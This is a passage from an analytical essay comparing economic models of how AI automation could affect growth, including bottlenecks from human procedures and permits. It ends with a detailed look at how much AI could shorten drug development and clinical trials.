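This long-run figure is extremely sensitive to Φ. It would be 9 percent if Φ were 0.9. If the automation rate were half as high, Φ would be about 0.57 and long-run growth only 1.3 percent. In the January version, Φ was above 1, so growth would eventually become explosive. Yet that version put output in 2060 only 19 percent above its trend, close to the 13 percent in the March version. The results for the next few decades therefore seem much more reliable than the long-run results.

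The choice of σ also matters. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, cites an example from a recent working paper by the two people who wrote *Past Automation and Future AI* (new version, November 2026). If tasks worth 1 percent of GDP become ten times more productive, output rises by less than 1 percent, but if they become ten times less productive, output immediately falls by 68 percent.

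The formula from the previous section gives a fall of 68 percent at σ = 0.2, but 39 percent at 0.3 and 8 percent at 0.5. A two-thirds fall is plausible if the electricity supply fails, but not for most activities of that size. A σ of 0.2 therefore seems too low for the average task, at least once companies have had time to find workarounds.

### Objections to the simulations

Coey, who wrote about the January version, rejects the assumption that AI leaves the research process itself unchanged. In the model, the number of new ideas each year is

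*q* × *R*^λ × *Q*^φ

where *R* is research spending, *Q* is the stock of existing ideas and *q* is a constant. Jones and Tonetti set λ to 1 and φ to −2, based on earlier research. If the stock of ideas doubles, the same spending then produces only a quarter as many new ones. Coey thinks that AI could raise φ by helping scientists find and combine earlier work, and could raise λ by helping them choose what to study.

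This objection could change the long-run result. If φ rose from −2 to −1, Φ in the slow simulation would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4 and growth would eventually explode. But that would probably still take decades, since the fast simulation has a higher Φ and takes 40 years.

Coey also rejects a single stock of ideas, because it can't represent AI that speeds up AI research specifically. He suggests adding digital workers as a separate input that companies could multiply through investment. Digital workers could remove a shortage of programmers or analysts, but they couldn't give an approval that the law requires from a person. Coey hasn't built the alternative model, and he concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

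The blog Bayesian Investor rejects the slow automation rate instead. With general-purpose robots arriving around 2030, it forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the faster simulation. One of its arguments is that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show AI's effects. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that automation has sped up since.

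The other argument relies on a graph from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, showing that the length of tasks AI can complete is growing rapidly. The blogger sees the same pattern in other tests of cognitive work and assumes it will extend to physical work. Most of the disagreement with Jones and Tonetti depends on that assumption. The blogger believes Jones and Tonetti's model would produce much faster growth with these assumptions, but doesn't report a simulation.

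### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues don't infer the pace of automation from history. Their model takes it as an input and calculates the economic results. Five inputs describe AI's role in production:

- the share of tasks that AI can affect
- how widely companies use it for those tasks
- how much more productive it makes each task
- how much of its use replaces people rather than helping them
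- how many new human tasks appear for each task that AI takes over

Two more describe how hard it is to change occupation and how slowly wages adjust. In the model, σ is 0.5, AI directly affects only cognitive work (such as management, sales and office jobs), and robotics does not advance rapidly.

| Result in 2030 | Modest scenario | Substantial scenario | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
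| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour's share of income (now about 60%) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The modest scenario ends slightly above Acemoglu's estimate. In the substantial scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but people still do most of it without AI, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* In the extreme scenario, AI outperforms people at the vast majority of knowledge tasks, companies adopt it quickly, and by 2030 it does almost half of today's cognitive work. Anthropic thinks this would probably require AI systems that improve themselves.

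Annual growth of 15 percent adds only 32 percent to GDP by 2030 because most of the acceleration comes after 2027. Anthropic writes that the economy would double every 4.5 years at that rate, but the model gives little reason to expect the rate to last. The growth comes from AI rapidly taking over cognitive work, which can happen only once. After that, physical work would limit output unless robots improved too. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because their model leaves out robots.

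In the extreme scenario, wages end up 11.5 percent lower than without AI in cognitive occupations and 34 percent higher in all others. This difference shows that non-cognitive work has become scarce.

Moll and Imas correctly point out that even Anthropic's own model reaches double-digit growth only in its extreme scenario. But this is little evidence of how likely such growth is, because Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. Some reviewers of an early draft considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment, while others felt that the modest one understates what is already visible in the data.

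The team also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 about their expectations of AI. The questions covered when AI would be able to do eight cognitive tasks of increasing difficulty, how widely people would use it, how much more productive it would make them, how much it would work by itself, and how long displaced workers would need to find new jobs.

When the researchers put the median answers into the model, GDP in 2030 was about 10 percent higher than without AI, close to the substantial scenario. Around 10 percent of respondents gave answers in line with the extreme scenario. The respondents did not forecast GDP directly, so the GDP figure depends on the model as much as on their opinions.

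### Why faster research adds little by 2030

Faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent in all three scenarios. One reason is that research includes physical tasks, such as running experiments, which AI in this model can't take over. The other is that new ideas add only a little to productivity each year, and four years is too short for much to accumulate. Suppose ideas normally raise productivity by 1 percent a year and AI increases the effective amount of research by 10 percent on average. If ideas arrive in proportion to research, the extra research raises productivity by only 0.4 percent over four years.

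Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of this effect "likely a lower bound". Their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation reinforce each other, so it can't produce an explosion driven by research with any inputs. According to Anthropic, more than one reviewer argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

### Permits and sign-offs in the models

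Neither model explicitly includes permits, waiting periods or sign-offs. In Jones and Tonetti's model, companies use machines for a task as soon as machines are cheaper than people. The model can represent a law that requires a person's approval only as a task that machines never take over.

The brake can also enter the Anthropic Institute's model as slower adoption. The model treats each contract review, for example, as a separate item, and an AI review of one contract is a poor substitute for a missing review of another. The contracts that people still review without AI therefore limit the gain from reviewing the rest faster.

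These substitutes for real procedures could make the brake too weak. Jones and Tonetti let workers move freely to the remaining human tasks, which an agency's budget may prevent. Their task lists also leave out any approval step that governments introduced after 1950. The historical data reflect the delays that procedures caused at the time, but people then produced designs and applications at human speed, so the data can't show what happens when ten times as many arrive.

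Both models could also overstate the brake because they treat every task as necessary, whereas a legislature can abolish a permit. Anthropic mentions permitting only as an example of knowledge work that AI could speed up, which would lead to more construction projects and higher wages for builders. AI could speed up the paperwork, but not the waiting periods set by law.

The formula behind both models gives a rough idea of how much a procedure with fixed capacity could matter. Suppose that approvals account for 1 percent of spending and their number can never grow, while everything else becomes more productive. Total output then rises as follows:

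| Improvement in everything else | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.93 times | 1.97 times | 1.98 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 6.1 times | 9.2 times |

At σ = 0.3, the fixed procedure would lower growth only from 4.7 to 4.6 percent a year if everything else doubled over 15 years. But it would lower growth from 16.6 to 12.8 percent a year if everything else improved tenfold in that time. A small procedure that can't expand would barely change Moll and Imas's baseline, but it could lower the growth rates that Amodei considers possible by several percentage points.

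## Why do some economists think growth could still explode?

In the models so far, growth stays slow mainly because people are scarce. A company can order more machines, but the number of workers grows only as fast as the population. According to Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, labour is probably the only key input that can't readily expand along with the economy. If AI could do people's work, companies could buy labour much as they now buy machines, and standard growth models predict that growth would then speed up greatly.

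### When companies can buy labour

A textbook model that goes back to the economist Robert Solow shows the difference. Companies produce output Y with capital K and labour L:

Y = A · K^0.3 · L^0.7

where A is productivity. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year with capital worth 300, and invests 20 units a year in more capital. L and A stay fixed, and nothing wears out. Capital grows by 6.7 percent in the first year and output by 2 percent. By the time capital has doubled, output has risen by only 23 percent and growth has slowed to 1.2 percent, because each machine has fewer workers to run it.

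Now suppose companies can spend the 20 units on AI workers as well as machines. If both double, output doubles too, and so does the amount available for investment, so growth no longer slows down. The growth rate depends on what an AI worker costs.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu fit this model to US data. Their formula for long-run growth is

*g* ≈ 1,262 · *s* / *c*^0.7

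where *s* is the share of output invested and *c* is the cost in dollars of an AI system that does one average worker's job. They put *c* at about $15,000, based on chip prices in 2023 and a rough estimate of how much computation the human brain performs. An economy that invests 20 percent of its output would then grow by 30 percent a year without any new technology.

This result is very sensitive to the cost. At $150,000, which matches a higher estimate for the brain, growth would be 6 percent. The $15,000 figure also leaves out robot bodies. Industrial robots for jobs such as spot welding cost around $100,000, and if every AI worker needed one, growth would be about 7 percent.

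The formula also ignores wear and tear, although the cost estimate assumes that a chip runs for only three years. If chips and other capital lost 30 percent of their value each year, growth in the example would fall from 30 percent to zero. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that investing 40 percent of output, as some East Asian countries have done, would bring it back to 30 percent. The cost of computation was also halving about every two and a half years, and two halvings would raise growth to about 49 percent even with that much wear.

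### More workers, more ideas

The argument gets stronger if AI workers also do research. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which implies that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 percent. If the economy doubles its machines, AI workers and research, the extra machines and workers double output, and better technology raises that doubled output by about 25 percent, making the economy about 2.5 times as large. It can then invest in an even bigger expansion, so growth keeps accelerating.

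With Bloom's estimate, growth accelerates as long as doubling the machines and AI workers raises output by more than 60 percent, so it can accelerate even with some shortage of land or other inputs. But as long as people remain essential for some tasks, the gain from each doubling shrinks and eventually falls below 60 percent. Growth could then accelerate for a while and slow down again.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, replace the single stock of ideas with several research sectors and describe two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one sector makes researchers in other sectors more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into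 explosive growth* states this condition in terms of money, requiring that each dollar the economy spends on running AI models ultimately return more than a dollar of output.

Suppose that every 1 percent improvement in technology leads to another 0.6 percent through the technological loop. The next round adds 0.36 percent, and the total levels off at 2.5 percent. Suppose also that the economic loop adds 0.5 percent for every 1 percent, which would level off by itself too. With both loops running, each 1 percent leads to a further 1.1 percent, so each round of improvement is larger than the last.

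Davidson and colleagues use trends in AI progress to run a simple simulation in which machines do all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Growth in the simulation becomes infinite within six years, even though people still do most of the work outside software. With bottlenecks, however, this result holds only if machines continue to take over tasks fast enough, so it doesn't apply to an economy where people permanently keep an essential group of tasks.

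### Growth while people keep some tasks

Erdil and Besiroglu's third argument concerns the one-off gain from automating most of the economy. It uses the formula for workers who can move to the remaining tasks. If σ is one third, output rises eightfold when people keep 25 percent of tasks and 89-fold when they keep 5 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu think buyers might insist on human work for 5 to 10 percent of today's tasks.

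The economy's annual growth rate depends on how long the change takes. An eightfold rise is 30 percent a year if it takes eight years, but only 7 percent a year if it takes 30.

The formula also assumes an unlimited supply of AI work. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the US workforce. Companies would have to build far more chips, or better ones, to come close to the full gain.

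Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that in GATE, a model of AI and the economy, growth may exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires automating about 50 to 70 percent of tasks. As a rough check, if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, automating 30 percent of them doubles output, provided workers can move to the remaining tasks. Doubling output takes about four years at 20 percent growth, so automation would have to continue for growth to stay that high.

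### How quickly the last human tasks disappear

Much of the disagreement is about how quickly the last tasks will be automated. The table assumes that σ is 0.5, that machines are infinitely productive at the tasks they take over, and that displaced workers move to the remaining tasks.

| Share of tasks people still do | Growth if machines take over 1% of the original tasks each year | Growth if machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year |
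|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 2% |
| 50% | 4% | 2% |
| 10% | 23% | 2% |
| 5% | 56% | 2% |

Erdil and Besiroglu expect an outcome something like the one in the middle column. They argue that even slow automation would eventually cause a boom, because the last tasks to be automated are the ones holding everything else back. But if automation stopped permanently with 10 percent of tasks still done by humans, growth would climb to just over 20 percent a year and then end.

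Clancy and Besiroglu debated this in *The Great Inflection?* in 2023. Matt Clancy, then a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, described a simple model of research that resembles the right-hand column and is based on work by Aghion and colleagues. Each year, every task needed to invent new technologies takes 1 percent more hours because discoveries get harder, while machines take over 1 percent of the tasks. This automation frees just enough workers to cover the extra hours, so growth stays at 2 percent, as it did in the twentieth century.

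Besiroglu agreed that explosive growth most likely requires faster or complete automation, and he expects AI to bring it. Earlier machines took over small parts of production and required costly changes around them, whereas AI that can do everything a person can might take over many tasks at once. He thinks developers will have enough computing power to automate 90 percent of tasks within a few decades of having enough for 20 percent. Clancy pointed out that the computing power used to train AI had grown 100-million-fold in a decade without economic growth speeding up. That is fairly weak evidence, since the AI systems of 2023 could do few jobs without supervision.

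The MIT economists Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia describe a slower path in *Data-Driven Automation*. In their model, AI learns a task from data that companies generate by doing it. If tasks are poor substitutes for one another, companies must keep producing the ones AI does badly, and so they keep collecting the data that AI needs to improve. Machines eventually take over almost every task if

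σ ≤ 1/η

where η measures how strongly additional data raises AI's productivity. The economy then escapes the Baumol effect. A low σ holds growth back in most other models, but here it helps machines take over the tasks that cause the delay.

Automation can still take a very long time, because people do some tasks more cheaply than AI even when AI could do them. With a fixed amount of capital, the human share of tasks falls according to a power law. It might be 40 percent after 10 years, 20 after 20, 10 after 40 and 5 after 80. If companies invest in more capital, however, growth explodes in finite time.

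This conclusion depends on machines being allowed to do any task once they have enough data. If a law requires a doctor's signature, a doctor must still sign every time, however much data the earlier signatures have produced.

### Land, energy and building time

Erdil and Besiroglu also ask whether AI-driven growth would run into shortages of things other than labour. They note that growth has accelerated about thirtyfold since the agricultural era, and that one new bottleneck, population growth, appeared during that time. From this, they use a simple statistical rule to estimate a 40 percent chance that another will appear before growth speeds up tenfold.

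Their estimate is lower, between 10 and 33 percent, partly because land and energy are plentiful. Cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5 percent of habitable land, and the Earth receives roughly a thousand times as much solar energy as people use. Even without gains in efficiency, output could grow about a hundredfold, which would take more than 17 years at 30 percent a year.

These figures measure how much land and sunlight exist, not how soon anyone could build on the land or collect the energy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* cites the historian Ian Morris, who considers an economy thirty times larger impossible with the resources people currently use. Companies would have about a century to develop substitutes if the economy grew to that size at 3.5 percent a year, but only 13 years if it grew at 30 percent.

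Building also takes time. Erdil and Besiroglu test this with a model in which investment adds to the capital stock only after a delay. If the average delay is *D* years and growth would otherwise be *g*, growth falls to

(√(1 + 4*gD*) − 1) / (2*D*)

| Average delay | Growth would otherwise be 10% | Growth would otherwise be 30% | Growth would otherwise be 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9% | 24% | 62% |
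| 3 years | 8% | 19% | 43% |
| 10 years | 6% | 13% | 27% |

Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of a delay that reduces growth to roughly 60 percent of its original rate, and conclude that the effect "can be safely ignored" because other parts of the calculation are more uncertain. This seems too quick, since a three-year delay would reduce growth from 30 percent to 19 percent, well below their own threshold for explosive growth. The effect is so large because the delay recurs in every round of investment, as field tests do in the two-year machine cycle described earlier. Even with a ten-year delay, though, growth could still be several times the historical rate.

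### Fewer human steps for each unit of output

How much a human step limits output also depends on how often production needs it. If an office can process 3 percent more cases each year and companies reduce the number of cases per unit of output by 10 percent a year, output can grow by 14 percent a year. For output to grow by 30 percent a year, companies would have to reduce cases per unit by 21 percent a year.

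Companies can reduce the number of human approvals they need. A lawyer might approve one contract template instead of a thousand separate contracts. A bank manager might approve the rule for granting loans and then check 5 percent of the loans, which would let the manager oversee twenty times as many.

An established company may find such changes difficult because its staff, software and customers rely on the old process. A new company can leave out the step from the start if only company policy, and not the law, requires it. But new companies need time to grow. If they begin with 1 percent of an industry's output and grow by 50 percent a year while the established companies' output stays the same, they take about 11 years to reach half.

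Research can also be reorganised. Besiroglu suggests launching tens or hundreds of rockets at nearly the same time instead of testing one design a year. He also expects AI to design more informative experiments and to replace some physical experiments with simulations. Clancy considers these ideas speculative.

Running more tests in parallel probably helps, but the benefit of each additional test shrinks quickly. Suppose that new designs vary randomly around the current one, following a bell curve. The best of 1,000 designs is then only about twice as large an improvement as the best of ten. Running 1,000 tests in one year does only slightly better than running ten tests a year for two years, with the second round based on the winner of the first, so saving that year takes 50 times as many tests.

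Besiroglu also expects investors to focus on bottlenecks, since the work that remains scarce becomes more valuable. Clancy agrees, but points out that rising wages already gave companies this incentive throughout the twentieth century, and growth didn't speed up. A later section covers whether the same pressure would also lead to changes in the rules.

### The five assumptions of Moll and Imas

Moll and Imas accept that explosive growth is possible in theory. They note that a textbook Solow model with fairly innocent-looking numbers can produce it. In their view, however, double-digit growth in the next 10 to 15 years is extremely unlikely because five assumptions would all have to hold:

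- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People continue to spend heavily on whatever AI automates.
- Someone buys the additional output, and companies invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

The assumption about spending matters because an industry's contribution to GDP growth depends on its share of spending. An industry that receives 10 percent of spending and grows by 50 percent a year adds 5 percentage points to GDP growth. If its products become so cheap that its share falls to 2 percent, the same growth adds only 1 point. A larger share of spending then goes to things AI hasn't fully automated, such as messy jobs, services that buyers want a person to provide, and goods that need scarce materials.

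Weak demand is a different problem, and the Solow model can't show it because the model assumes that all savings are invested. Suppose workers receive 60 percent of income and spend 90 percent of it, while owners of capital receive 40 percent and spend half. Consumption is then 74 percent of output, and investment must make up the other 26 percent. If AI reduces the workers' share to 45 percent, consumption falls to 68 percent and investment must rise to 32 percent. Companies will invest that much only if they expect to find buyers later. If they don't, factories stand idle and the economy produces less than it could.

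Erdil and Besiroglu mention the same shift of income as a possible advantage, since owners save more and higher saving pays for more AI workers. Which effect is stronger depends on whether companies want to invest the extra savings. Governments could support demand by cutting interest rates or giving people money, so weak demand seems more likely to slow an expansion than to prevent it.

The other assumptions differ in how necessary they are. Cyberattacks would have to recur to matter much for long-run growth, since a single attack that destroyed 5 percent of output would set back an economy growing at 10 percent by only about half a year. Explosive technological progress would make double-digit growth much easier, but it isn't required. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, growth reaches 30 percent with no technological progress, provided that AI workers are cheap enough.

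A list of five assumptions can also make an outcome look less likely than it is if readers treat the assumptions as independent. If each had a 70 percent chance of holding independently, the chance that all five hold would be 17 percent. But AI that quickly automates most work would probably automate much research too, so if one assumption holds, another is more likely to hold. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly argue that if AI turns out to be good at getting around one obstacle to explosive growth, it is more likely to get around the others.

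### Disagreements about theory and about timing

Moll and Imas disagree with Erdil and Besiroglu mostly about timing. Moll and Imas make no claim about the economy of 2080 or 2100. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that if AI can do nearly all human work, the chance of explosive growth this century is between one third and two thirds. Both pairs would be right if growth stayed at 5 percent until 2040 and exploded later.

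Clancy and Besiroglu both assume AI that can do most or all human tasks, but Clancy puts the chance of explosive growth lasting at least a decade at 10 to 20 percent, while Besiroglu puts it at 65 percent.

Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow the spread of AI. Crops need time to grow, people have only so many hours to watch films, and robots may have to learn some jobs at the pace of a human apprentice. Some work is also zero-sum, so if two rival advertisers both get better AI, neither may sell more than before. Clancy doesn't think any single bottleneck would prevent explosive growth, but he thinks many of them together probably would.

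He also distrusts growth models outside the conditions that economists built them to explain. Besiroglu replies that growth accelerated after the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and that several models suggest it could do so again. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups may disagree because of starting beliefs like these rather than beliefs about AI.

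Human procedures can limit output permanently or temporarily. If a law permanently reserves an essential task for people, the ceiling on output is permanent and the theory itself changes. The ceiling is only temporary if companies or governments eventually remove the human step, even if that takes 30 years. An economist who looks only at the next 15 years of growth may not be able to tell whether the ceiling is permanent.

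## How much of the wait for a new medicine could AI remove?

A new medicine takes about 15 years to get from an idea to approval, and more than half of that time goes to trials in people. For drugs that succeeded between 2011 and 2020, *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports an average of 10.5 years from the first trial to approval. Estimates for the earlier work vary more. *AI in Drug Discovery* gives three to six years from choosing a biological target to the first trial. *A Guide to In Silico Drug Design* cites an average of 2.6 years from making the compound to first testing it in a person. The table uses an assumed five years for all work before the trials.

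| Stage | What happens | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Researchers choose a target in the body, such as a protein, and look for a compound that acts on it | 2.4 years |
| Preclinical work | They test the compound in cells and animals | 2.6 years |
| Phase 1 | A small group of people takes the drug to check its safety | 2.3 years |
| Phase 2 | Doctors test in patients whether the drug does anything useful | 3.6 years |
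| Phase 3 | A large trial checks whether the benefit is real | 3.3 years |
| Review | The FDA or another regulator decides | 1.3 years |
| Total | | 15.5 years |

Most drugs that enter clinical trials are never approved. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* cites an analysis of 7,455 drug programmes between 2006 and 2015, in which a drug that entered Phase 1 had a 9.6 percent chance of approval. Phase 2 had the lowest success rate of any stage, with 31 percent of drugs going on to Phase 3. Another large analysis found an overall success rate of 13.8 percent. At these rates, companies start trials of seven to ten drugs for each one approved.

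### If discovery and review took no time

Amdahl's law applies directly to these durations.

| Change | Time from idea to approval | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 years | 1 |
| Review takes no time | 14.2 years | 1.1 times |
| Discovery takes no time | 13.1 years | 1.2 times |
| Discovery and preclinical work take no time | 10.5 years | 1.5 times |
| Discovery, preclinical work and review take no time | 9.2 years | 1.7 times |
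| The same, and trials take half as long | 4.6 years | 3.4 times |

Even if the FDA approved every application on the day it arrived, patients would get new drugs only about 8 percent sooner. Perfect discovery would help more, but it would make the whole process less than twice as fast, because the trials would still take 9.2 years. That figure is uncertain, and an older estimate puts the time from the start of trials to the application at 6.7 years. If that estimate is right, removing everything else would make the process almost twice as fast.

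The gains would also come late. If AI made discovery and preclinical work instantaneous today, the first additional drugs would reach patients in about 2037. This delay is one reason the current number of approvals is weak evidence of AI's effect. The FDA still approves around 50 drugs a year, according to *Time*'s *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials* (Perrigo, 2026). *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites a count of 75 AI-discovered molecules that entered trials between 2015 and 2023. Even if 18 percent eventually succeeded, they would add only 13 or 14 drugs, about a quarter of one year's approvals.

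### Rentosertib

Insilico Medicine, for example, used AI to identify the target and help design the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Santoro (2026) writes that Insilico went from choosing the target to a finished candidate in about 18 months for roughly $2.6 million, work that traditionally takes four to six years.

The drug then entered ordinary trials. In a Phase 2 trial, 71 patients at 21 Chinese sites took rentosertib or a placebo. After 12 weeks, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). This is encouraging for a disease that normally gets worse, but the groups were small and the trial lasted only 12 weeks.

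The Phase 3 trial will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients for 52 weeks. Insilico announced that the first patient received a dose on 9 September 2026, and the lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if things go well. Treatment will take one year of that, and a review of average length would take another 1.3. That leaves roughly 8 to 20 months to recruit patients and analyse the results.

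Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026) calls the trial "surprisingly traditional". Insilico's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that the company's fastest projects reach a drug candidate in 9 to 18 months, but "after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic".

### Where the time goes inside a trial

Amodei told Patel that clinical trials might take a year once AI designs better drugs. Ruxandra Teslo, co-founder of the Clinical Trial Abundance project, argues in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that he confuses how likely a trial is to succeed with how long it takes. A company must still recruit patients and follow them over time, even if everyone is confident that the drug works.

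Before recruiting can start, an ethics committee must approve the trial, and hospitals and their lawyers must agree to contracts with the company. If the committee meets once a month, even a perfect application has to wait for the next meeting.

Recruiting takes longer when few people have the disease or when many trials compete for the same patients. AI can search medical records for people who qualify, and a company can add hospitals. If 40 hospitals each enrol four patients a year, a 320-patient trial fills in two years, and 80 hospitals could fill it in one. These methods work for one company, but if AI produces ten times as many candidates for a rare disease, there may not be enough patients for all the trials.

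How much AI can speed up a clinical trial depends largely on how long doctors have to wait for the disease to run its course. Suppose contracts and ethics approval take six months, recruiting takes a year and analysis takes another six months. If doctors follow each patient for one year, the trial lasts three years, and removing all the other delays would make it three times as fast. If they follow each patient for four years, the trial lasts six years, and removing the same delays would make it only 1.5 times as fast.

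Formation Bio, a company that uses AI to run trials, says it can save up to half of a trial's time. According to Perrigo, the company speeds up tasks such as recruitment and regulatory filings but does not shorten the treatment period. It can therefore halve a trial only if treatment takes less than half of the trial's time. That may be true for a three-month treatment but not for a drug that prevents fractures over several years.

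### Osteoporosis and the cost of waiting

Osteoporosis, which weakens the bones, is Teslo's main example of a disease where good drug candidates haven't been enough. Researchers can predict quite well from rats whether a drug will work, and 84 percent of Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58 percent for all diseases. Yet only two candidates are in late-stage trials. To show that a drug prevents fractures, a company has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. Cheap generic drugs probably also discourage investors.

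Trials that count events such as fractures can be shortened somewhat by enrolling more people. Following 10,000 people for four years gives 40,000 person-years, the same as following 40,000 people for one year, so both trials should record about the same number of fractures. But the larger trial would cost much more to recruit, and it could miss the benefit of a drug that takes two years to strengthen bones.

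Another way to save time is to use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that predicts the outcome patients care about. For example, a trial can measure bone density long before enough participants have broken a hip to show whether a drug prevents fractures. AI could help find such measurements, but Teslo's account of the 12-year effort to qualify bone density as an endpoint suggests that science is often not the main obstacle. Companies held the trial data separately, few people had a reason to pay for work that would benefit everyone, and the regulatory process was long and unclear.

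Surrogates also affect which drugs companies develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that the FDA had accepted surrogate endpoints for about 92 percent of approvals in blood cancers but only about half in solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private investment. The study estimated that getting a treatment to market one year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23 percent. If AI makes discovery cheap for all diseases, companies may therefore concentrate on those with quick trials, while drugs against ageing or slow chronic diseases fall further behind.

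### How AI-discovered drugs have performed

Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group examined AI-discovered drugs that had finished at least one trial phase by the end of 2023. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that 21 of 24 (88 percent) passed Phase 1, compared with 40 to 65 percent of drugs in general. In Phase 2, about 40 percent succeeded, roughly the usual rate.

This is probably because the two phases test different things. Phase 1 mostly tests properties of the molecule, such as whether the body absorbs and tolerates it. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the drug's target helps patients, and a molecule can block its target perfectly without helping them. As *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* puts it, AI "does not yet de-risk the biological question". In 2025, the company Recursion dropped its leading AI-discovered drug after early signs of a benefit did not last.

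The Phase 1 result is probably more than luck. The 95 percent confidence interval for 21 successes out of 24 is about 68 to 97 percent, and its lower end is just above the historical range. Bias is a bigger concern. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out that much of the data came from the companies themselves, which use the label "AI-discovered" loosely. Critics also say that many of these drugs act on well-understood targets, where safety problems are less common. The Phase 2 figure is based on even fewer drugs, so it doesn't rule out a moderate improvement.

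According to Santoro, the Boston Consulting Group analysis concludes that AI roughly doubles a drug's chance of reaching the market, from 5–10 percent to 9–18 percent. All of that gain comes from Phase 1, where trials are cheapest. Santoro gives average costs of $4 million for a Phase 1 study, $13 million for Phase 2 and at least $20 million for Phase 3. With one study per phase, raising the Phase 1 success rate from 50 to 85 percent would cut trial costs per successful drug by only about 11 percent.

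### What better candidates could change

Better drug candidates would increase the number of new drugs more than they would shorten the time each one takes. Suppose hospitals can run only a fixed number of Phase 3 trials. About 58 percent of these trials succeed today, so if AI made all of them succeed, they would lead to about 1.7 times as many approvals. Raising the success rate in Phase 1 alone would not add approvals, because the number of Phase 3 trials would stay the same.

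Drugs that work much better could have a larger effect, because they need smaller trials. A common rule of thumb for the number of patients in each group is

*n* ≈ 16 / *d*²

where *d* is the drug's average benefit divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much results vary between patients. This gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting the benefit. With a *d* of 0.3, each group needs about 178 patients, but with a *d* of 0.6 it needs only 44. A drug that is twice as effective needs a quarter as many patients.

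AI might also do this by predicting which patients will benefit. If a drug helps only half of patients, and a test can identify them in advance, enrolling only those patients doubles the average benefit in the trial.

If the three-year trial described earlier needed a quarter as many patients, recruiting would take three months instead of twelve, and the trial would still last more than two years. But the same pool of patients could fill four times as many trials. If all the drugs in those trials worked, approvals per Phase 3 patient would rise about sevenfold. This is an upper limit, since few new drugs are twice as good as the best existing treatment.

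Safety also limits how small trials can get. If a drug causes serious harm in one of every 1,000 patients, a trial in which 300 people take it has only a 26 percent chance of seeing even one case. For a 95 percent chance, 3,000 people must take it. Regulators could approve drugs after smaller trials and watch for harm afterwards, which they already do to some extent. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* finds an average of 3.2 post-approval trials per drug. With smaller trials before approval, patients would get useful drugs sooner but take on more of the risk.

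### The FDA's national priority vouchers

The FDA has tested how far it can shorten its own review. In June 2025, under Commissioner Marty Makary, it announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher. A company with a voucher could expect a decision within one to two months instead of the usual 10 to 12. To qualify, a drug had to serve at least one of five national priorities, such as meeting a large unmet medical need, improving affordability or moving production to the United States.

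According to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, companies submitted parts of their applications early so reviewers could begin before the rest was ready. The review team then discussed its recommendation with a council of senior officials. The legal standards for approval stayed the same.

The FDA awarded 22 vouchers and has approved 12 of the drugs, several at least eight months sooner than usual, as McGovern (2026) reports in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*. The approvals include a new weight-loss pill and the first gene therapy for genetic hearing loss, so the quick reviews weren't limited to simple cases. Other reviews were easier, such as the one for a higher dose of the obesity drug Wegovy, which the agency already knew well.

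These results show that a review can be much shorter when an agency gives it priority. They are weaker evidence that the FDA could do this for every drug, because the selected products got extra attention from reviewers and senior officials. The one- to two-month target also excludes the work reviewers did before the application was complete. Eight months is only about 4 percent of the 15.5 years from idea to approval.

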